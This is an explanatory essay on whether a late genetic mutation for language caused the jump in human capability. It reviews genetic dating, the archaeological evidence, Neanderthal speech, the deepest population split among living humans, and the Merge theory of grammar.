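# Did a Late Genetic Change for Language Cause the Jump in Human Capability?

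## The hypothesis and the genetics needed to judge it

The late-mutation hypothesis is the claim that a genetic change within roughly the last 200,000 years gave *Homo sapiens* full language and so caused the jump in human capability. A stronger form, the single-mutant hypothesis, is that one mutation, arising in one individual, was enough.

Both try to explain why humans and chimpanzees live so differently despite being close genetic relatives. Single-letter changes in DNA account for a 1.23% difference between the two species, according to *On the association between chromosomal rearrangements and genic evolution*; including small insertions and deletions raises the figure to as much as 5%. Complete sequences have widened the gap somewhat. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) found that 12.5–27.3% of an ape genome did not line up one-to-one with the others,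 partly because repetitive DNA is hard to align.

Fossils that most researchers assign to *Homo sapiens* go back more than 200,000 years. Archaeologists group art, ornaments and varied tools under the name behavioural modernity and take them as signs of minds like ours. These once seemed to become common only about 50,000 years ago. If the modern body evolved so long before the behaviour, something else must have changed, and a mutation could have rewired the brain without changing the skeleton.

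### The timeline and why its dates move

| Event | Date range |
|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee line | 5.5–6.3 million years ago in the newest genome comparison; other estimates run from 5 to 10.6 million |
| Split from the ancestors of Neanderthals and Denisovans | about 510,000–825,000 years ago on slower mutation rates; about 275,000–383,000 on a faster one |
| First *Homo sapiens* fossils | about 300,000 years ago, or somewhat later on a stricter definition |
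| Deepest split among living populations | about 310,000–200,000 years ago |
| Main dispersal from Africa | about 70,000–50,000 years ago |

Most of these dates come from counting mutations, which are changes in DNA that a parent can pass to a child. Mutations build up at a roughly steady rate, so the number of differences between two genomes shows roughly how long ago they shared an ancestor. If each line gains μ changes per letter per year, two lines that parted *T* years ago will differ at a fraction *D* = 2μ*T* of their letters. Researchers can observe *D* directly, but they have to estimate μ, and published estimates have differed by a factor of two.

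The split from the Neanderthals and Denisovans shows how much this matters. Neanderthals are an extinct human group from western Eurasia, and Denisovans were their relatives further east, whom geneticists first recognised from a finger bone in Denisova Cave in Siberia. In *The complete genome sequence of a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains*, Prüfer, Racimo and colleagues (2013) sequenced DNA from a Neanderthal woman's toe bone found in the same cave. They placed the split between these archaic groups and modern Africans at 4.23–5.89% of the way back to the point where human and chimpanzee DNA diverged.

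To turn that percentage into years they needed a rate. The fossil record had suggested one change per billion letters per year. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at 1.30% of letters in this calculation, so *T* = 0.013 / (2 × 10⁻⁹), or 6.5 million years, and the archaic split falls 275,000–383,000 years ago. Direct comparison of parents with their children gave half that rate. Every date then doubles, and the split moves to 550,000–765,000 years ago. (The chimpanzee figure doubles too, to 13 million years, but that is the age of the DNA divergence. The ancestral population was large and already varied, so lines of DNA had parted long before the species did.)

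Later evidence favours the slower rate. *Genome sequence of a 45,000-year-old modern human from western Siberia* (2014) compared that man's DNA with the DNA of people alive today. The extra mutations in living people, gained since he died, imply a rate of 0.4–0.6 per billion letters per year. Fossils also support the slower rate. *Dental evolutionary rates and its implications for the Neanderthal–modern human divergence* explains that the people found at Sima de los Huesos in Spain already belonged to the Neanderthal side of the family 430,000 years ago, so the split has to be older than that, which rules out the whole of the younger range. *Estimating divergence times from DNA sequences* dates the split to 510,000–707,000 years ago, and Reich (2026), in *Hypothesis*, gives 694,000–825,000 based on a newly sequenced Denisovan.

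Some younger dates come from a single part of the genome. Mitochondrial DNA, which mothers pass on, puts the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans at 387,000–495,000 years ago in Reich's summary. For the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons, Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) estimate about 395,000 years ago in *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure*. These shared ancestors can be more recent than the separation of the two populations because relatives of early modern humans interbred with the ancestors of Neanderthals some 200,000–300,000 years ago. Neanderthals ended up with the mitochondria and Y chromosomes of those relatives.

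Which fossils count as the first *Homo sapiens* depends partly on how the species is defined. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) places the species in Africa more than 300,000 years ago, based on fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. Those fossils mix archaic and more modern features, and *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* lists the ways they have been classified since the 1960s, including as African Neanderthals and as a late-surviving archaic population. The usual alternative is the Omo I skeleton from Ethiopia. *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa* gives it a minimum age of 233,000 ± 22,000 years, based on volcanic ash above it.

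By then the ancestors of people alive today had already begun to separate. Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced the genomes of 28 people who lived in South Africa between 10,200 and 150 years ago. They estimate that this population diverged from all others about 310,000–240,000 years ago. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research*, a review, dates the corresponding split of the Khoe-San, the indigenous peoples of southern Africa, to 300,000–200,000 years ago, and that of the central African hunter-gatherers to about 200,000 years ago. These dates depend on the method as well as the mutation rate. According to *The deep population history in Africa*, one widely used family of programs consistently gives more recent dates, perhaps because it reports the midpoint of a long separation.

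The dispersal that populated the rest of the world came much later. The Siberian man's ancestors interbred with Neanderthals 7,000–13,000 years before he lived, or about 52,000–58,000 years ago. Prüfer and colleagues estimate that people outside Africa still carry 1.5–2.1% Neanderthal DNA.

### One allele from a single carrier to fixation

Suppose that 150,000 years ago every human had the letter A at a particular position on a chromosome, as chimpanzees and gorillas still do. A copying error then gives one child a G there. This stretch of DNA now exists in two versions, or alleles. The version with A is called ancestral, and the version with G is called derived. Geneticists usually identify the ancestral allele by checking which version apes carry, as Prüfer and colleagues did.

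The effect of the G depends on where it sits. In coding DNA, which specifies proteins, it may replace one of a protein's building blocks with another. In regulatory DNA, it leaves the protein unchanged but alters when, where or how strongly a gene is active. For example, it might keep a growth gene switched on for longer in the developing brain. Many mutations have no noticeable effect.

People have two copies of most chromosomes, so a population of 10,000 holds 20,000 copies of this position, and the G begins as one of them. It will most likely disappear within a few generations, even if it is useful, because its carrier may die young or happen to pass on the other copy. If it survives, and each copy raises the expected number of surviving offspring by 1% (a selection coefficient, *s*, of 0.01), the ratio of G copies to A copies grows by a factor of about 1.01 per generation. The G then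 takes ln(20,000) / ln(1.01), or roughly 1,000 generations, to go from one copy in 20,000 to half of all copies, and about as long again to replace the remaining A copies. At 29 years per generation, the whole process takes about 58,000 years, or about 12,000 years if *s* is 0.05.

The G has reached fixation when everyone in the population carries it and nobody carries the A. An allele with no advantage can also reach fixation by chance alone, and chance has a larger effect in smaller populations.

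The relevant number is therefore the effective population size, not the head count. This is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would evolve as the real one does. It is usually much smaller than the number of people alive, since many people leave no children and people rarely choose mates at random from the whole species. Jakobsson and colleagues infer an effective size of up to about 30,000 for the ancestors of the southern Africans they studied around 200,000 years ago, and about 10,000 by 20,000 years ago. They caution that their large estimates for the period before 300,000 years ago may be inflated because the population had split into separate groups.

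Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so as the G becomes common, the letters that were on either side of it in the first carrier become common too. Recombination, the exchange of pieces between a parent's two chromosome copies, gradually breaks this association, but there is little time for that if the G spreads fast. The rapid spread of a beneficial allele along with nearby DNA is called a selective sweep, and it leaves unusually little variation around the allele. New mutations slowly restore the variation, so old sweeps are harder to see than recent ones.

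A sweep is evidence that something in the region helped its carriers, but it does not identify the DNA letter responsible or the trait it affected. Sweeps are also not rare. Yoo and colleagues found 143 candidate regions in apes for sweeps in which a single new allele takes over.

The example so far has assumed one well-mixed population. The real population had been dividing for a long time, which makes a late mutation harder to explain. Every human population today has full language, including the Khoe-San, so an allele that everyone needs for language must either predate the deepest splits or have spread between the separated populations later through interbreeding. A mutation that arose 300,000 years ago would be old enough to predate the splits. One that arose in eastern Africa 50,000 years ago would have had to reach the far south, where Jakobsson and colleagues detect no gene flow from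 eastern or western Africa between roughly 150,000–200,000 years ago and 1,400 years ago.

That result does not rule out an allele crossing between lineages. *Hunter–gatherer genetics research* reports signs of intermittent gene flow between all the African hunter-gatherer lineages, and a few migrants are enough to carry a very useful allele across, perhaps too few for a whole-genome test to detect. Still, the later the proposed date, the more undetected gene flow the hypothesis requires.

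### Five premises

The late-mutation hypothesis sounds like one idea, but in the form that most people have in mind it needs five things to be true:

1. Human behaviour changed suddenly, and did not build up piece by piece.
2. It changed late, within the last 200,000 years or so.
3. Language was the cause of the change.
4. Language rested on a genetic change, and was not simply something that people with older brains invented and improved.
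5. That genetic change was small: a single mutation, or very few.

The fifth premise can be true only if the fourth is, and the single-mutant hypothesis is an extreme version of the fifth. Otherwise the premises are largely independent. For example, behaviour could have changed suddenly but early. Reich points to the period from about 500,000 to 350,000 years ago, when the Levallois technique, a new way of preparing stone cores, spread along with better methods of fixing tools to handles and much wider use of fire. Neanderthals used Levallois tools as well. Behaviour could also have changed late but slowly, with ornaments appearing in one region and new weapons in another, tens of thousands of years apart.

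A sudden, late change in human capability might have had nothing to do with language. Denser populations, in which inventions were less likely to be lost when their inventors died, could have caused it. Language may also have caused the change without a new allele, if people whose brains had long been capable of grammar built it up over generations, as they did toolmaking. *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the further possibility that cultural innovation came first, and natural selection then favoured alleles that suited the new way of life. Geneticists would then find real sweeps in brain genes even though the hypothesis had cause and effect reversed.

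The size of the genetic change is a separate question from its timing. Hundreds of alleles, each with a slight effect, could together have produced the capacity for language within the last 200,000 years. Or a single mutation might have produced nearly all of that capacity 800,000 years ago, in an ancestor we share with Neanderthals. The change would then have been small and genetic but not late, and something else would have to explain the archaeological record of the last 100,000 years.

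Evidence for one premise therefore does little to support the others. If each of the five premises has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole hypothesis has about a 17% chance.

Defenders of the hypothesis start from different premises. Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, holds that a mutation affecting the brain, probably one that made full language possible, set off a burst of new behaviour around 50,000 years ago. The computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky argue that a single mutation, before people left Africa, supplied Merge, the operation that joins two linguistic units into a set that can itself be joined to other units. Early readers of the research on FOXP2, a gene linked to speech, took its apparent date as the genetic evidence Klein had lacked, as in Stanford Magazine's *New Evidence Supports Klein* (2002). People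 debating the speed of AI progress cite the case because, if a small change to an ape's brain once produced an enormous jump in capability, a small change to the design of an AI system might do the same.

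## Klein's late neural mutation and the archaeological record

Richard Klein's case for a late change to the brain starts from ten kinds of behaviour that, in his view, archaeologists could first detect between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago (Klein 1995, *Anatomy, Behavior, and Modern Human Origins*). By his account, people began to shape bone, ivory and shell into standard forms such as points, awls and needles. They made undisputed art, caught fish, dug relatively elaborate graves, laid out their camps around built hearths and shelters, and carried good stone over scores or even hundreds of kilometres. Their tools came in more types, which changed faster over time and differed more between regions. Populations reached densities close to those of recent hunter-gatherers, and people first settled the coldest parts of Eurasia.

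Klein's oldest securely dated evidence came from Enkapune ya Muto in Kenya's Rift Valley, where people were making ostrich eggshell beads and more standardised stone tools by 46,000 years ago. Comparable finds first appear about 43,000 years ago in southeastern Europe and two or three thousand years later in western Europe. Klein interpreted this order as a sign that people had gained new abilities in Africa, then spread to Europe and replaced the Neanderthals.

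Klein was puzzled by the long delay before that. By 100,000 years ago people with modern or nearly modern skeletons were living in Africa and in what is now Israel, where fossils from the caves of Skhul and Qafzeh date to 110,000–80,000 years ago. Klein accepted that these people flaked stone skilfully, collected pigments, made fire at will, hunted large mammals and sometimes buried their dead. But they made few types of tool, hardly varied them over vast areas and long periods, took their stone from nearby, did not fish, and left no undisputed ornaments. They resembled Neanderthals in all this, and Klein concluded that they were "cognitively human, but not cognitively modern".

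### A brain change that skulls do not record

Klein had two reasons for looking to the brain for an explanation. First, brains and behaviour had advanced together earlier in human evolution. The oldest stone tools he knew of, for example, date from about the time when brains began to grow, some 2.4 million years ago. Second, body and behaviour had both evolved slowly, more or less in step, until around 50,000 years ago, after which culture changed faster and faster while the skeleton stayed nearly the same. A change in the brain that made people better at innovating would explain both the faster cultural change and the stable skeleton, since people who can invent warm clothing have less need to evolve bodies suited to the cold.

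The obvious alternative is that people had long been capable of modern behaviour but began to show it only after some social or technical change. Klein called this explanation more circular than his own because it leaves that change unexplained. A mutation needs no further cause, since copying errors happen by chance. But his objection is weaker than it looks, because a growing population or a shift in climate need not have a cultural cause either, and could have set off cultural change among people whose brains stayed the same.

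Klein was frank about the main weakness of his proposal. Brains had reached roughly their present size more than 150,000 years ago in both Africa and Eurasia, so any later change must have affected their internal organisation, and fossil skulls preserve very little evidence of that. Neanderthal skulls differ strikingly in shape from modern ones, but nobody could tell from the shape whether Neanderthal brains had worked differently. The only evidence for the proposed brain change was therefore the archaeological pattern that Klein had introduced it to explain.

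He was just as cautious about language. He suggested that the change had allowed rapid speech built from distinct sounds, but called the hard evidence for this circumstantial and fragmentary. In 1995 he wrote only of a neural change, but in *The Dawn of Human Culture* (2002), written with Blake Edgar, he proposed outright that a chance mutation had produced the change.

### Vyshedskiy's two children

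Andrey Vyshedskiy, a neuroscientist at Boston University, has proposed a far more detailed version. *Recursive language and modern imagination were acquired simultaneously 70,000 years ago* (RIO Journal, 2019) argues that a mutation slowed the development of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, in two or more children, who then acquired recursive language and modern imagination together. Recursive language allows phrases to contain other phrases, so a limited stock of words can produce an endless number of sentences.

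Vyshedskiy links language to imagination through an ability he calls prefrontal synthesis, deliberately combining remembered objects into a new mental picture. "The snake ate the frog" and "the frog ate the snake" have the same words and grammar. In his account, a listener grasps the difference by assembling a different scene for each.

Vyshedskiy argues that children learn to do this only by using recursive language while their prefrontal cortex is still maturing, and that in earlier people it matured too soon. A mutation that delayed this maturation would have given children longer to learn. But a single child with the mutation would have had nobody to learn from, because the people around them had many words but no recursive sentences. Two such children growing up together could have invented recursive language. They would presumably have been siblings who inherited the mutation from one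 parent, since two unrelated children would hardly ever acquire the same new mutation at the same time. Vyshedskiy named the hypothesis after Romulus and Remus, the twins of Roman legend.

Vyshedskiy's version makes predictions that Klein's does not. A child who carries the allele but meets no recursive language in the early years should grow up without full prefrontal synthesis. Researchers can look for this in living people, for example in deaf children who first encounter a sign language late. The allele should also affect how fast the prefrontal cortex matures, whereas Klein's hypothesis is compatible with almost any change to the brain's organisation. Klein expected modern speech to be new, while Vyshedskiy assumes that people had a large vocabulary long before the mutation. Evidence of early speech would therefore count against Klein's hypothesis but not Vyshedskiy's.

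Vyshedskiy's argument also requires the archaeological record from before 70,000 years ago to lack objects whose makers had to combine things nobody had ever seen together. His example of such an object is the lion-man, an ivory figure from Germany that is part human and part lion, dated in RIO Journal to 37,000 years ago. Simple beads and lumps of pigment would not count. But a figure carved 37,000 years ago gives only a latest date for the ability to imagine it, which might have been 70,000 or 300,000 years old by then.

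According to Neuroscience News, the people who acquired full language this way had both the allele and the recursive language that they taught their children. In Vyshedskiy's account, they then spread out of Africa. That migration does not explain how populations within Africa that had already lived apart from them for a very long time also came to have both.

### African finds older than 50,000 years

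Klein's ten behaviours point to a change in the brain only if they appeared together and late. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000) that they did not. Archaeologists had worked longest in Europe, where modern people arrived with their habits already formed, so a slow development in Africa looked like a sudden revolution. McBrearty and Brooks reviewed evidence from the Middle Stone Age, the African period that began at least 300,000 years ago and ended about 40,000 years ago. They found the supposedly new behaviours scattered across it, with stone blades and ground pigment appearing early, and fishing and bone tools much later.

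Excavators have since added to the list. Sehasseh, Fernandez and Kuhn (2021), in *Early middle Stone Age personal ornaments from Bizmoune Cave, Essaouira, Morocco*, reported the oldest shell beads yet found. *Trajectories of cultural innovation from the Middle to Later Stone Age* (2020) traced ornaments, bone artefacts and ochre, an iron-rich pigment, through the layers of a Kenyan cave. The philosopher William Lane Craig's survey *When Did We Become Human?* (2021) collects the finds of pigment and the burials. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, cite the main discoveries from Blombos Cave on the South African coast.

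| Site | Find | Age in years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Rivers, Zambia | 176 fragments of pigment | 400,000–260,000 | Craig |
| Kapthurin Formation, Kenya | More than 70 pieces of red pigment | About 285,000 or older | Craig |
| Katanda, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Barbed points and signs of fishing | 155,000–90,000 | Klein |
| Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | 33 shell beads, many from the dated deposits | At least 142,000 | Sehasseh and colleagues |
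| Qafzeh, Israel | At least four burials, one with deer antlers; pierced and ochre-stained shells | 120,000–90,000 | Craig |
| Blombos Cave, South Africa | Ochre workshop; engraved ochre; abstract drawing | 100,000; 77,000; 73,000 | Miyagawa and colleagues |
| Panga ya Saidi, Kenya | Several key innovations | By 67,000 | *Trajectories of cultural innovation* |

Not every row counts against Klein, who already accepted that people collected pigments and buried some of their dead before 50,000 years ago but doubted that either meant much. They might have used red iron oxide to treat hides, for instance. He pointed out that worked pieces of it are more common at older sites in southern Africa than at much younger ones whose inhabitants certainly painted on nearby rocks. The archaeologist Francesco d'Errico, whom Craig quotes, replies that the engraved pieces from Blombos make a purely practical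 use unlikely. Craig adds that some people chose intense reds, fetched pigment from far away and heated it to change its colour, none of which is obviously necessary for treating hides.

The beads and barbed points are harder for Klein to explain, because he had listed ornaments and shaped bone as signs of the modern mind.

### Dating, rarity and preservation

In 1995 Klein gave two reasons to doubt isolated early finds. Objects can move down from younger layers in ways that even a careful excavator cannot detect. And among the vast number of stones and bones at ancient sites, some will resemble crude attempts at art by chance. He therefore proposed to accept only "relatively large numbers of highly patterned objects from well-documented contexts".

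By that standard Katanda was a problem, and Klein, who co-authored one of the papers reporting the finds, called it perhaps the most serious obstacle to his account. He questioned the dates, which came from hippopotamus teeth and the sands covering the site. He also asked why larger, well-excavated sites of apparently the same age elsewhere in Africa had no shaped bone tools and no trace of fishing. Poor preservation could not explain the missing tools, because those sites had yielded plenty of animal bone.

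The reply about dating is now much weaker. *New Blombos Cave evidence supports a multistep evolutionary scenario* (d'Errico, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2023) describes pierced seashells from sites across Africa and western Asia between 140,000 and 60,000 years ago. A few beads might have slipped down from a younger layer at one cave, but that accident, or a dating error, is much less likely to have occurred at site after site in both regions. The excavators at Bizmoune also have dozens of beads of a recognisable kind from a documented context, which is close to what Klein asked for.

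Klein's point about rarity has held up better. Most Middle Stone Age sites still have no beads or engravings. But people can have a capacity without leaving durable evidence of it. Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist at Durham University, examined the belongings of three present-day African forager groups. These people talk, tell stories and hold rituals like everybody else, but he found that they would leave little lasting evidence of symbolic behaviour because they own few things, mostly made from materials that rot. The archaeologist Steven Mithen has objected that people who drew in sand and tattooed their skin would surely also have carved some bone and stone. His objection seems reasonable for a whole continent over 100,000 years, and the finds in the table fit it, but it is much less convincing for any one site or region.

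Klein himself noted that archaeologists had found no conspicuous break around 50,000 years ago in the record of southern China and neighbouring southeast Asia. Yet on his account, people with fully modern minds spread across Asia at about that time. If their arrival brought no obvious change in artefacts, the lack of modern artefacts in Africa 80,000 years ago is poor evidence that the people there had different brains. His list also includes the ability to settle northern Asia, which nobody living in Africa could have shown.

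### Doubts about behavioural modernity

The archaeologist John Shea thinks the whole idea of behavioural modernity is a mistake. Hoffecker's *Information, complexity and the evolution of Homo sapiens* quotes his description of it as "qualitative, essentialist, and a historical artifact" of research that began in Europe. Archaeologists drew up the list of modern traits from finds in Ice Age Europe, then searched other continents for the same items and judged the people there by how many they had.

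Shea suggested measuring behavioural variability instead, meaning the extent to which people did things in recognisably different ways. Stone tools are the most plentiful evidence, so he compared the ways of making them at eastern African sites of different ages. If minds had changed around 50,000 years ago, toolmaking should be markedly more varied at younger sites than at those of the earliest *Homo sapiens*. Shea found no significant difference. His test is fairer to Africa than a checklist of European traits, but it could miss such a change, because stone tools might stay equally varied while people transformed their language, clothing or social life.

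Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region, with two more decades of discoveries than McBrearty and Brooks had. They found no point at which modern behaviour appeared as a complete package. They also rejected the main alternative, a gradual build-up across the whole continent. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different periods, with long stretches of little change. In one part of southern Africa, for example, a set of local innovations disappeared after about 80,000 years ago, as the climate shifted to mostly winter rain.

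Such disappearances are hard to reconcile with a mutation as the cause. An allele that has reached fixation does not disappear for ten thousand years and then return, but a craft can disappear when the people who practise it die out, move or lose touch with their neighbours. Scerri and Will conclude that people had similar cognitive capacities throughout, and that population size and contact between populations played a key part in the different ways they expressed them.

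Scerri and Will themselves describe an eventual change, in which connected populations took many millennia to reach the point where each generation could reliably build on the inventions of the last. A defender of Klein could say he meant this change, and that the earlier beads and engravings were false starts, but only by giving up most of his original argument. That argument required people before 50,000 years ago to be incapable of making such things, and they were evidently capable of it.

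### Neanderthal symbols and Neanderthal speech

The ancestors of Neanderthals separated from ours long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. If Neanderthals also had symbols and language, the simplest explanation is that both groups inherited the capacity for them from their common ancestor. A mutation within *Homo sapiens* would then explain much less.

Klein was troubled by the Châtelperronian, a style of toolmaking found in France and northern Spain. He dated it to a millennium or two between 42,000 and 36,000 years ago. At the Grotte du Renne, a cave southeast of Paris, it includes shaped bone tools, pendants and the remains of what were probably huts, along with three teeth of Neanderthal type. At Saint-Césaire, in western France, excavators found a partial Neanderthal skeleton with the same kind of stone tools. Neanderthals may have copied their new neighbours, modern humans, but Klein asked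 why people who could learn such things did not adopt them more widely and survive. He admitted that he had no compelling answer.

Copying would not explain the older evidence that Craig collects. Researchers dated mineral crusts that had formed over painted markings and hand stencils in three Spanish caves. They found that the markings were more than 64,000 years old, which places them some 20,000 years before *Homo sapiens* is thought to have reached Europe. Pigments and seashells from Cueva de los Aviones, also in Spain, have been dated to more than 115,000 years ago. Somebody built a ring-shaped structure deep inside Bruniquel cave in France about 176,500 years ago.

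Other archaeologists dispute the cave-art dates. Uranium in the crust decays to thorium at a known rate, so a higher proportion of thorium indicates a greater age. If water has washed out some of the uranium, the crust will appear older than it is. Researchers also disagree about what the finds mean. Craig reports that 35 of 58 Middle Palaeolithic burial sites in Europe and the Near East belong to Neanderthals, but people may bury a body for many reasons, and a grave need not imply ritual. Marc Hauser and colleagues, whom Craig quotes, hold that Neanderthals left no unequivocal evidence of symbolic behaviour. But American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* cites João Zilhão and Francesco d'Errico, who argue that the pigments, pierced beads, burials and varied artefact styles together challenge any claim that symbols were unique to *Homo sapiens*.

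The Spanish paintings may turn out to be younger than they seem, but it would take several separate errors to explain away all the evidence. Klein's sharp contrast between Neanderthals and modern humans looks much less secure than it did in 1995. He also suggested that the difference in behaviour might have kept them from interbreeding, but Neanderthal DNA in living people has since shown that they did.

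Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, went further and concluded that Neanderthals had something like modern speech and language. They used evidence from linguistics, genetics, fossils and archaeology to argue that these abilities arose before the last common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, about half a million years ago. Such an early date would contradict both Klein and Vyshedskiy, though it would not rule out a single mutation in that ancestor.

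The anatomical evidence concerns speech more than language. A Neanderthal from Kebara in Israel had a hyoid almost identical to a modern one. The hyoid is a small bone that anchors the tongue and sits above the larynx. Neanderthals' middle-ear bones also fall within the modern range, and modern ears are particularly sensitive to frequencies that matter in speech. Philip Lieberman, a specialist in the evolution of speech, objected that a hyoid alone does not show where the larynx sat. He calculated from the proportions of the skull that Neanderthals could not have produced certain vowels, such as those in "tea" and "to". Other researchers have challenged the calculation. Lieberman himself did not infer from it that Neanderthals lacked language, and some living languages do not use those vowels.

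Part of Lieberman's work counts more directly against Klein. The low larynx of modern adults makes choking more likely, so natural selection should have removed it unless people benefited from the clearer speech it allowed. Lieberman found this fully modern anatomy in the people of Skhul and Qafzeh, who lived about 100,000 years ago. If he was right, people were already benefiting from articulate speech some 50,000 years before the genetic change that Klein thought made it possible. Klein could still reply that the decisive change was to the brain's control of speech, or to syntax, neither of which would change the anatomy of the throat.

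### The deepest split between living populations

Archaeology can only reveal what people did, and the gap between doing and being able to do leaves room for endless argument. Miyagawa and colleagues avoid it by reasoning from people alive today:

1. Every living population has full language, and the world's roughly 7,000 languages are built in strikingly similar ways.
2. The first division among the ancestors of living people separated the forebears of the Khoisan of southern Africa from everybody else.
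3. If the capacity for language had evolved after that division, some population today should lack language, or have a markedly different form of communication. None does.
4. The capacity must therefore have existed before the division.

Miyagawa and colleagues gathered 15 studies from 2007 to 2023 to date the division. Nine used whole genomes, three used mitochondrial DNA and three used the Y chromosome. Each study gave a range of dates, with lower limits from 53,000 to 178,000 years ago and upper limits from 110,000 to 210,000. For the whole-genome studies, the median lower limit was 108,000 years and the median upper limit was 162,000, with a midpoint of 135,000. The midpoint for all 15 studies was similar, at 133,000. They settled on about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000.

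This is the latest date the capacity could have appeared. They say it might be much older, and that the argument cannot establish when people first used it to talk.

The first step is solid. How children learn language is better evidence for it than similarities between languages, which might have arisen because people everywhere need to communicate about the same things. As Craig notes, a child from any population who grew up among speakers of any language would learn it without difficulty. It would be a remarkable coincidence if two separated populations had each evolved the same capacity independently.

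The date is less certain. A median makes sense if the studies' errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out, but six of the nine whole-genome studies relied on the family of programs that tends to give more recent dates, or on a closely related program. Results published since then have widened the range. *A catalogue of early diverged contemporary human genome variation* (2026), based on the genomes of 150 living Khoe-San and 40 other southern Africans, puts the divergence of the San at about 115,000 years ago. Jakobsson and colleagues obtained a date of 310,000–240,000 years ago from ancient southern African genomes. They checked whether interbreeding with an older, unknown group could explain such an early date and concluded that it did not.

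The choice of genomes probably explains part of the disagreement. Popular Archaeology's *Becoming human in southern Africa* reports that DNA from eastern African herders and western African farmers appears in the south after 1,400 years ago. Living Khoe-San people have some of this ancestry, which makes their genomes more like those of other Africans and can make the split look more recent. Many of the ancient individuals lived before the newcomers arrived, so the older dates deserve more weight than they get from Miyagawa and colleagues, who dismiss a figure of 300,000 years as "clearly implausible".

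The case against Klein holds whichever of these estimates is right. Even the youngest is more than twice as old as his 50,000 years, and well before Vyshedskiy's 70,000. An older split would strengthen the case by pushing the capacity further back.

Later gene flow, which could have carried a younger allele south, is a more serious objection. The migrations of the last 1,400 years are far too recent for such an allele to have reached everyone. Over about 48 generations, a selection coefficient of 0.05 would have increased the ratio of derived to ancestral copies roughly tenfold. An allele that began in a tenth of the southern gene pool would now be in about half of it, and many Khoe-San would still lack it. This explanation would also mean that southern Africans had no full language until the newcomers arrived, although they had long been painting on rock.

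A defender of Klein therefore has to assume that migrants came much earlier, in numbers too small for Jakobsson and colleagues to detect. There is no direct evidence for this.

The argument also has a gap that does not involve migration. Both branches could have inherited an allele that was still rare when they separated 135,000 years ago, and it could then have spread in each of them. With a selection coefficient of 0.01, a new allele takes about 58,000 years to reach fixation, so the process might have ended only some 77,000 years ago. The date of the split therefore limits when the mutation arose more than when everyone had it. This does little to support Klein's case, because an allele that spread so slowly, in two populations that were out of contact, would hardly have caused a sudden change in behaviour at the same moment in both.

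Miyagawa and colleagues also claim that language set off the spread of modern behaviour. They accept that pigments, burials and ornaments appear earlier, but argue that these became routine only after about 100,000 years ago, some 35,000 years after their date for the split. They think language organised and accelerated developments that were already under way. This inference is much weaker than the one about the split. Their 135,000 years is only a latest date, so the true interval between capacity and behaviour could be almost any length. If Jakobsson and colleagues are right, the interval was at least 140,000 years, which is a long time for a trigger to take effect. The beads from Bizmoune, which are at least 142,000 years old, also suggest that some of the behaviour was well established before the supposed turning point.

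The split therefore rules out Klein's and Vyshedskiy's dates for the mutation, unless migrants later carried the allele between populations. A single earlier mutation would still be consistent with the split.

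## Merge and the argument that language came in one step

The best-known case for a single mutation comes from a theory of grammar. In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky (2016) argue that the core of language is one operation, Merge, which is so simple that it could have arisen in a single step.

Merge takes two linguistic units and forms a set that contains both. Each unit can be a word or a set that Merge has already formed. In an example from *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (Martins and Boeckx, 2019), merging *the* and *book* gives {the, book}, and merging that set with *bought* gives {bought, {the, book}}. The inner brackets show that *the* and *book* are more closely grouped with each other than with *bought*.

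A set has no order, so {the, book} and {book, the} are the same object. Speakers have to put words in order because they can say only one at a time, and languages differ in the order they use. English, for example, puts the verb before its object, while Japanese puts it after. Another procedure labels each set, so the rest of the grammar treats {read, books} as a phrase built around a verb.

Because Merge can work on its own results, even a tiny vocabulary gives an unlimited number of structures. Suppose a language has three words. Joining each pair of different words gives three sets, for six objects in all. Joining each pair of those six gives 15 sets, or 18 objects with the original words. The next round brings the total to 156, and the one after that to 12,093. Most of these would be gibberish in any real language. But the process has no end, because anyone who has built a structure X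 can build the larger structure {the, X}. Real sentences grow in the same way, from "Mary left" to "Tom said Mary left" to "Ann heard Tom said Mary left".

When the two units are separate, as *bought* and {the, book} are, linguists call the operation external Merge. In internal Merge, one unit is already part of the other. For example, internal Merge can combine *what* with {boys, {eat, what}} to form {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. English speakers pronounce only the first *what*, as in "guess what boys eat", but still understand it as the thing eaten.

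### From Merge to one mutation

Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, had already made much the same case as *Why Only Us*, with Berwick and Chomsky among the authors. The argument runs as follows:

1. Language, at its core, is Merge.
2. Only humans have Merge.
3. One either has Merge or does not have it.
4. Language appeared within a short time.
5. It therefore arose through one small genetic change.

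In 1957 Chomsky used 26 detailed rules to describe a fragment of English, and it was hard to see how such a complex system could have evolved. By the 1990s some linguists were asking how few rules a grammar needs. The boldest answer is the Strong Minimalist Thesis, which holds that Merge and a general requirement for efficient computation explain much of human syntax.

Berwick and Chomsky support this with sentences such as "instinctively, birds that fly swim". Although *fly* is closer to *instinctively*, everybody understands that the birds swim by instinct, because listeners go by the nesting of the phrases, in which *fly* is one level deeper than *swim*. Children follow such rules by about age three, as early as researchers can test them. This is good evidence that grammar depends on nested structure, but weaker evidence for Merge, because several rival theories of grammar also include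 nested structures. Berwick and Chomsky themselves describe the Strong Minimalist Thesis as very far from established.

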